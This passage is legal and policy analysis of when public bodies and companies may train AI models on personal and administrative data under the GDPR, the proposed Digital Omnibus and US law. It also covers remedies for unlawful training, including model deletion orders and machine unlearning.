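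A tax office could not use OpenAI's argument, because Article 55(2) of the GDPR exempts public authorities from the one-stop shop. The CNIL would supervise a French tax office that trained a model, even if the office's software supplier were in Dublin.

### What the Omnibus article on AI would change

The Digital Omnibus would write the Cologne court's main conclusion into the GDPR. The new provision is Article 88c in the Commission's proposal and Article 88bis in the Council's mandate of 21 October 2026. As KIberblick explains, the Council's version would let a controller rely on a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), rather than consent, to process personal data for developing and operating an AI system or model.

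Companies already rely on this basis, so the article would mostly remove doubt about the first step of the test. A court could no longer hold that AI training is not a legitimate interest. Article 6(1)(f) would still require the company to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned.

The Council also specifies that safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis. That right may be weaker than the one Meta offered, because Article 21 generally requires people to give grounds relating to their own situation, whereas the Cologne court assumed that any user in doubt could object. A company that offered only what Article 21 requires could find it harder to pass the balancing test for old data.

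Under a narrower rule, a developer could keep health data and other special categories of data in a training set only if it had collected them incidentally. It would have to delete any such data it found or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties.

This would give developers a more secure legal position than the search engine rule that the Cologne court borrowed. They would also have to act on sensitive data they found themselves, without waiting for a request. But the rule would benefit developers that don't look very hard, unless authorities also insist on a serious search before training.

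### noyb's objection and the supporters' reply

The privacy group noyb considers the article far more drastic. In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder Max Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that companies would automatically have an overriding interest in any processing "in the context of AI", even when the data includes decades-old chats and posts or concerns people who were never their customers. It dismisses the references to Article 21 and to technical and organisational measures because those duties already apply.

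noyb is right about the safeguards, and the EDPB's distinction between extra measures and existing duties supports it. The claim that training would automatically be lawful is harder to accept, since the balancing test remains. noyb's real worry may be that authorities will treat a legitimate interest that lawmakers have endorsed as one that usually wins. That is plausible. The Cologne court had already cited the EU's ambition to lead in AI when it decided how much weight to give Meta's interest.

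The objection about old data also depends on purpose limitation. Article 88bis concerns the legal basis for training, not whether training is compatible with the purpose for which a company collected the data. If the stricter reading of the GDPR is correct, a company that wanted to train on messages from 2010 would still have to pass the Article 6(4) test. If courts in practice treat compatibility and legal basis as a single requirement, as the Cologne court nearly did, noyb's fear is much closer to the truth.

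Some governments also objected. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data, and then to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia disliked having a rule for one technology in a law that otherwise applies to all technologies. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, the European federation of education unions, opposed a leaked draft, arguing that it would let large technology companies exploit students' and teachers' data.

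Supporters reply that Europe cannot have leading technology companies if it doesn't let them use data. One of them is Aura Salla, a centre-right member of the European Parliament and one of its two lead negotiators on the proposal. She would prefer European data to stay in Europe for European companies, and wants the EU to raise the subject in trade talks so that American companies at least have to pay. White reports that the Irish government, which led the Council's negotiations, stresses lower compliance costs and more innovation.

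noyb answers that most European companies have neither the data nor the money to compete, so the American platforms would gain most. This seems a fair point about social media posts, which the platforms already hold. It is less convincing for a European hospital software company or bank, which has data that Meta lacks. Neither side's argument about competitiveness shows whether a particular use is fair to the people whose data it involves, which is why the balancing test would still matter.

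### Germany's vote and the remaining steps

According to noyb, the Council approved the mandate with Germany's support, but Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

Rudl's report is probably right about the vote, because it is more specific and gives Germany's reasons, including the lack of an impact assessment. It also fits with Austria's position. APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026), a press release of 8 October, reports that the Austrian government rejected an earlier compromise as not ambitious enough.

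But a country could vote against the mandate without opposing the AI article. Shortly before the vote, according to Ströbele Romero, Germany had held up the negotiations to propose exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR entirely. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026), an investigation for the campaign group LobbyControl, also describes Germany as supporting the industry's push to weaken data protection. So noyb may be wrong about the vote but right that Germany wanted looser rules.

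Article 88bis is still far from being law, and any part of it could change or be dropped. Parliament must first agree its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027. At the start of October, Salla and her fellow negotiator, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand, faced more than 1,500 amendments to their first draft, and they disagree about the basic aim. Kaljurand has said she will accept no compromise on data protection. Once Parliament has a position, it must negotiate a common text with the Council and the Commission, which Parliament and the Council must both adopt.

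The Omnibus package's changes to the EU AI Act went through a separate legislative process and have been in force since July. Reports that "the Omnibus" has passed may therefore refer only to those changes, not to the package's new rules on personal data.

### Administrative data in a company's hands

Some administrative data reaches companies through the people it concerns or their relatives. If a man posts his brother's disability decision in a public Facebook group to ask for advice about an appeal, Meta receives it from him and not from the benefits agency, so the agency's purpose for holding it does not bind Meta. On the Cologne court's reasoning, Meta could train on the post unless the man objected, and on his brother's diagnosis unless the brother asked to have it removed, though the brother may not know that the post exists.

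If the agency instead gives the decision letters directly to a company, the disclosure has to satisfy the rules for public bodies. The company's legitimate interest in receiving the letters does not permit the agency to send them.

The company would then have to pass the balancing test without most of the facts that helped Meta. The letters were never public. The claimants wrote to the agency because they needed money, and they have no account with the company where they could change a privacy setting. A right to object would help only if someone told them about the training in time. The company could remove names and filter the model's output, but those measures alone would probably not be enough to pass the test.

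Health data would be an even greater obstacle. A company that acquires disability claims knows that they describe people's illnesses, so it cannot call the health data incidental. Neither the Cologne court's reasoning nor the Omnibus rule on stray data would cover the claims, though both might cover a few remarks about illness in a large collection of letters about parking permits.

A new Article 25a in the Council's mandate could matter more to administrative data than the AI article. It would treat pseudonymised data as not personal for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind them. For example, a tax office might replace the names in a table of incomes with codes, keep the key and send the table to an AI company. If the company could not identify anyone, the GDPR would not apply to its training, so it would not need a legitimate interest. The tax office would still have to justify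 sending the table, because the data remain personal for it while it holds the key. If the company passed the table to someone who could identify the taxpayers, the GDPR would apply again.

This route suits tables much better than letters. It also isn't open to contractors that process the data on the tax office's behalf, because the Council would keep them under the GDPR in every case. A contractor that fine-tunes a model for the tax office works within the office's purpose and legal basis. If it used the same letters to improve its own product, it would become a controller and have to justify that use separately.

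Article 88bis does not give a tax office permission to train a model for its own work, because the article rests on a legal basis that public authorities cannot use for their tasks. The office could try to argue that building a general-purpose model to sell is not one of its tasks, but it would then have to explain why it was training the model on records that people had to give it for one of those tasks. The Council's safeguards apply whatever the legal basis, so the office would have to meet the article's duties even though it could not rely on the article for permission.

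## What happens to a model trained unlawfully

A tax office that trains a model without the permission it needs breaks the law as soon as it copies the records. By the time anyone complains, its staff may be using the model every day. In Europe, the legality of that use depends largely on whether the model still contains personal data. In the United States, the main difficulty is finding a lawsuit that can stop that use.

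### When a model still contains personal data

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model must meet two conditions for every person in its training data. The likelihood that someone could extract that person's personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both likelihoods must be judged against all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB does not define "insignificant" as a percentage.

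Some models cannot count as anonymous because of what they are designed to do. Examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice and a benefits agency's model trained to answer caseworkers' questions about named claimants from what it learned in training. For other models, the data protection authority decides case by case. It may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anyone can download. A model that counts as anonymous inside a tax office might therefore stop being anonymous if the office published the weights.

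Models sometimes repeat their training data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers extracted memorised text, including personal details, from ChatGPT and made image generators produce near-copies of training pictures. The paper also notes that a model trained on personal data will not necessarily leak it. In general, larger models memorise more, and a model is more likely to repeat a passage that occurs many times in the training data.

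Cleaning the data first reduces the risk but does not prove that the model is anonymous. Hong and colleagues examined CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. Its download software blurs faces by default, but they estimate that it misses at least 100 million. They also estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show people's CVs.

A model can also reveal what was in its training data without repeating any text. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tests whether a particular record was in the training set. Suppose a model's average error is 1.1 on the warehouse worker's disability claim and 2.6 on similar claims outside its training set. The gap suggests that the model was trained on the worker's claim. If the training set contained only disability claims, the attacker has learned that the worker made one. The attacker needs the claim's wording,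 or a good guess at it, so the attack is harder to use against private records than against public ones.

The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks that developers could test for, but warns that passing a test shows resistance only to that attack. The controller must document its tests and safeguards. If the authority cannot confirm from those documents that the controller took effective measures, it may find that the controller has failed to show compliance. The researchers who built Foresight, the NHS model, similarly could not show that it contained no personal data.

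### Using the model after unlawful training

The EDPB considered how unlawful training affects later use in three situations. It used "unlawful" to mean training without a valid legal basis. It did not analyse compatibility of purposes, so its conclusions apply to a breach of purpose limitation only by extension.

If a model contains personal data and the controller that trained it unlawfully also uses it, each use may process the unlawfully obtained data again. If an authority orders the controller to delete those data, the controller can't keep using them in the model. Without such an order, the authority has to decide how far the original breach affects the later use. If the controller relies on legitimate interests, the breach counts against it in the balancing test. A tax office would rely on its public task instead, and would have to argue that the task requires it to keep letters it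 unlawfully used for training in the model's weights.

Suppose the tax office gives the transport ministry its model, which contains personal data. The ministry is a separate controller, responsible for its own use of the model. It should check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The check should be more thorough if the model poses greater risks to the people in the training data. For a high-risk AI system, the EU AI Act requires the provider to declare that the system complies with data protection law. The EDPB accepts this declaration as evidence but not as proof.

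If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, running the model involves no personal data from the training set. The GDPR therefore does not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training does not affect it. If officials later enter a new taxpayer's letter, they need a legal basis for processing that letter, but the unlawful training does not make this processing unlawful.

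In all three situations, the authority can still act against the training itself. It can fine the controller, restrict the processing, or order the controller to erase part of the dataset. If erasing only part is not possible, it can order the controller to erase the whole dataset or the model, as long as this is proportionate. The GDPR lets each country decide whether authorities may fine public bodies, so in some countries such an order is the only serious penalty a tax office faces.

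### Why a purpose breach can leave no mark

Suppose the tax office trains a general-purpose model on taxpayers' letters even though this fails the compatibility test, then makes the model anonymous and sells it. The EDPB's reasoning about anonymous models seems to apply here too, because the GDPR no longer covers the model, whichever GDPR rule the office broke. The buyer can then use the model freely, even though the office trained it unlawfully.

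The objection is that the office keeps what it broke the law to get. Anonymity protects each person separately, but the office broke the law by using all the letters together. Under differential privacy with ε at 0.1, for example, including one person's letters changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. For 100 people together, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000, and for a million people there is effectively no limit. A model can therefore reveal almost nothing about any one taxpayer and still get much of its ability from all the taxpayers' letters together. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal to bind a model to the purposes of its training data would close this gap.

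Supporters of the EDPB's position can reply that the GDPR protects people by controlling information about them, and an anonymous model contains none. Authorities can also punish the developer for the unlawful training, and the EDPB stresses that a developer cannot escape the GDPR merely by asserting that its model is anonymous.

This reply is valid but limited, and it exposes a weakness in the deletion power. When an authority considers whether an order is proportionate, it may take into account the risks to the people in the training data. The better the office has anonymised the model, the smaller those risks are, and the harder it is to justify deleting the model. The authority may then be able to impose only a fine, if national law allows one.

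For now, this gap is limited for large language models because it is hard to prove that they are anonymous. It is easier to show that a small fraud classifier reveals nothing about individual taxpayers, so the gap matters more if a tax office sells such a classifier to a credit agency. National law can be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision that prohibits using data processed in breach of data protection rules, but the provision refers to data, so it might not cover anonymous weights.

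### Damages and prosecutions under the Privacy Act

The Privacy Act has no rule about models trained on unlawfully disclosed records, so people who object to the training have to use its general remedies. The Department of Justice lists four kinds of civil suit. Two let a court order an agency to correct a person's record or show it to them. In the other two, a court can award only money, either for inaccurate records that cause an unfavourable decision or for any other breach that has an adverse effect on someone. A claimant who objects to training would normally bring the last kind, usually within two years.

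The claimant must show that the agency's breach was intentional or wilful. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, negligence is not enough, and several trial courts have required plaintiffs to identify the official who disclosed their information. An agency whose lawyers had approved the training could argue that it made an honest mistake about unsettled law.

Claimants who meet that requirement must also prove "actual damages". The Act sets a minimum award of $1,000 for a person entitled to recover, but in *Doe v. Chao* (2004) the Supreme Court held that only people who have suffered some actual damages can receive it. Doe had claimed benefits for black lung disease, and the Department of Labor had put his Social Security number on notices it sent to other people. He was very worried, but he received nothing because he could not prove a loss.

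In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court limited actual damages under the Privacy Act to proven financial loss. Cooper, a pilot, had told the Social Security Administration about his HIV infection when he claimed disability benefits. The agency passed his records to transport investigators, who were comparing lists of pilots with benefit files. He sued over the humiliation and distress, but the Court held that the Act does not compensate for these harms.

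If the SSA unlawfully sent the warehouse worker's claim to an AI company, the worker would get no compensation for embarrassment. They might recover lost wages if they could prove that an employer dismissed them because of the model's output. Most of the other people in the training set would have no financial loss to prove. A bill from Senator Ron Wyden would add punitive damages and compensation for non-financial harm. Tax records already have better protection, because the Internal Revenue Code sets minimum damages of $1,000 for each unauthorised inspection or disclosure.

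Plaintiffs do get into court in some of these cases. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit By Fed Workers Allowed to Move Forward* (2026) reports that a Washington judge found federal employees had adequately alleged a concrete injury under the Privacy Act. The judge let them begin gathering evidence, but the Act does not necessarily compensate an injury that allows someone to sue.

Criminal penalties add little. Besides wilful disclosure, the crimes are obtaining records under false pretences and wilfully keeping a system of records without publishing a notice. The notice offence could matter if officials used a model to look people up by name, since the weights might then be a system of records with no published notice. But prosecutors would struggle to prove wilfulness while the law on this point is unclear. Court decisions collected by the Department of Justice confirm that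 claimants cannot start a prosecution by filing a civil suit.

### Using administrative law to stop an agency

Because the Privacy Act does not authorize injunctions against unlawful disclosure, most of the groups that sued over DOGE relied on the Administrative Procedure Act. The Congressional Research Service explains that plaintiffs under that Act must show that the agency's action is "final" and that they have no other adequate remedy.

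Courts disagree about both requirements. In 2025 Judge Cote of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that damages were not an adequate remedy in the OPM case because they would not stop the disclosures or undo their effects. The government had argued that the Privacy Act's limited list of injunctions also ruled out an injunction under the Administrative Procedure Act. Cote called this argument "Kafkaesque" because it would leave the plaintiffs with no way to stop an unlawful disclosure. The Fourth Circuit panel in the Treasury case was more sympathetic to the government. In a passage that the Office of Congresswoman Trahan quotes, the panel said Congress may plausibly have meant the Privacy Act's detailed remedies to rule out such suits.

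The requirement that agency action be final could be a greater obstacle to challenging in-house training. In *Alliance for Retired Americans v. Bessent* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the Treasury because its policy had been to share payment records only with its own employees. The judge regarded this as a routine internal decision, not final action. She thought a policy of sharing records outside the department would probably be final, because an agency cannot undo such sharing by itself.

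On that reasoning, a claimant could probably challenge a decision to send disability claims to an AI company, but not a decision to let the SSA's own engineers train on them. The claimant could argue that training is also hard to undo. The SSA could reply that it can delete its model at any time, but that reply would fail once it had published the weights.

Cote, by contrast, had held that an abrupt and risky departure from OPM's normal practice could be final action, and she ruled against OPM in October 2026. The question also remains open in Washington. Law360's *Summary Judgment Denied For Unions, Government On APA Claims* (2026) reports that another judge there declined to rule for either side on access to Labor Department records because the two sides disagreed about basic facts.

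Even a successful claimant might not get the model deleted. Setting aside an agency's decision does not by itself undo what the agency built as a result. According to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026), the OPM plaintiffs want the deletion of copies that DOGE's staff still hold. A claimant who wanted a court to order a model's weights deleted would have to argue that the weights are a kind of copy, which is easier if the model can repeat the records.

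### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

American companies already face a more direct remedy, which lawyers call "algorithmic disgorgement". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered some of them to destroy both the data they wrongly obtained and the models trained on it.

*A 21st Century Privacy Act*, a report from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, traces the practice to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica. The company had deceptively collected data through a Facebook app, and the order covered any algorithms or equations that originated even partly from those data. The order probably had little practical effect, because the company had announced in May 2018 that it was closing.

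In 2021 the FTC accused Everalbum, a photo app, of misleading users about facial recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had built from users' photos and videos, and to certify under penalty of perjury that it had done so. The FTC obtained similar orders in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data, and in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition. Most of these companies settled, so the orders are weaker evidence of what a court would impose on a company that fought the case.

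The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices covers businesses and individuals in commerce, not federal agencies such as the SSA or IRS. If an AI company promised not to train on disability claims and then did so, the FTC might order the company to delete the resulting model, but it could not give the same order to the agency that supplied the claims.

### A proposal to make deletion compulsory

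The Center for American Progress wants Congress to extend this remedy to government data. An agency or company that collected, shared or used personal records unlawfully would have to delete the records and any model built with them. It would also have to remove the model's outputs and any decisions based on the unlawful data. The rule would also apply to recipients who did not know the data were unlawful, and nobody could rebuild the model from the same data. Individuals could sue to enforce these duties, including on behalf of the public.

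The proposal treats use beyond a legally authorised purpose as a violation, and it has no exception for anonymous models. An agency therefore could not keep the benefit of a purpose breach, whereas the EDPB's approach may allow it to. But the proposal would apply only if the agency had first broken some other rule. If the Privacy Act permits the SSA to train a model with its own staff, there is no violation, and the proposal would not require deletion.

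The exceptions would be narrow. An agency could keep a model if the unlawful data were incidental and had not materially influenced it. If immediate deletion would seriously disrupt an essential public service, an independent body could allow a delay of up to 90 days, and a federal judge could extend it once by up to another 90. Higher costs or inconvenience would not justify a delay. If a government employee uploaded unlawful data to a public chatbot without the vendor's knowledge, a judge could decide whether deleting the whole model would be fair.

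Removing decisions made with the model is the hardest part to defend. If an unlawfully trained model had helped caseworkers approve thousands of disability claims, those claimants might lose their approvals because of the agency's mistake. A rule that required the agency to review refusals but left approvals in place would be fairer to them. The Center for American Progress also acknowledges that it can be difficult to prove whether a developer used particular data and whether the data influenced a model. It does not say how much evidence should be enough to require deletion.

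The Office of Congresswoman Trahan suggests a more flexible version, in which courts could order the deletion of data or models but Congress would balance this power against agencies' need to provide services. That seems more workable for benefits systems. But judges might rarely order deletion once an agency depended on its model, which would reward agencies for deploying models quickly.

### Removing one dataset from a trained model

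Deleting a whole model would be harder to justify if engineers could remove only the unlawful data. The only method certain to work is retraining the model without that data. This may take only hours for a fraud classifier, but for a large general-purpose model it means repeating pre-training, which can cost many millions of dollars.

Fine-tuned models are easier to deal with. If a benefits agency fine-tuned a purchased model on disability claims, it can delete its own version and return to the original. Engineers often store the changes from fine-tuning in a small separate file, in which case they only have to delete that file.

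Developers can also prepare for removal before training. They can divide the training data into ten parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. If all the tax letters are in one part, removing them means repeating about a tenth of the work, but if the letters are spread across all ten, the developer has to retrain all ten models. This method suits classifiers better than large language models, which lose ability when each one sees less data. A simpler precaution is to train on the disputed data last and keep a copy of the weights from before that stage.

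Without such preparation, engineers can try "machine unlearning", which adjusts the finished weights. One technique reverses the training step. If the model learned to predict "boxes" after "I can no longer lift", the software shifts the weights to make that word less likely. Too large a shift also damages the model's ordinary English. Experiments have shown that material that seemed to be gone can return after further fine-tuning, sometimes on only loosely related text. The EDPB mentions techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" only as possible safeguards. Filters that block certain answers are weaker still, because they leave the weights unchanged.

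Unlearning works best on specific content, such as one family's address or a passage from a particular claim, so it could help a tax office make its model anonymous. It is much less useful for removing what the model learned from millions of letters about how people explain debts and late payments, because no single passage contains that knowledge. An authority that wanted the office to give up the benefit of that knowledge would have to order the office to delete the model or retrain it without the letters.
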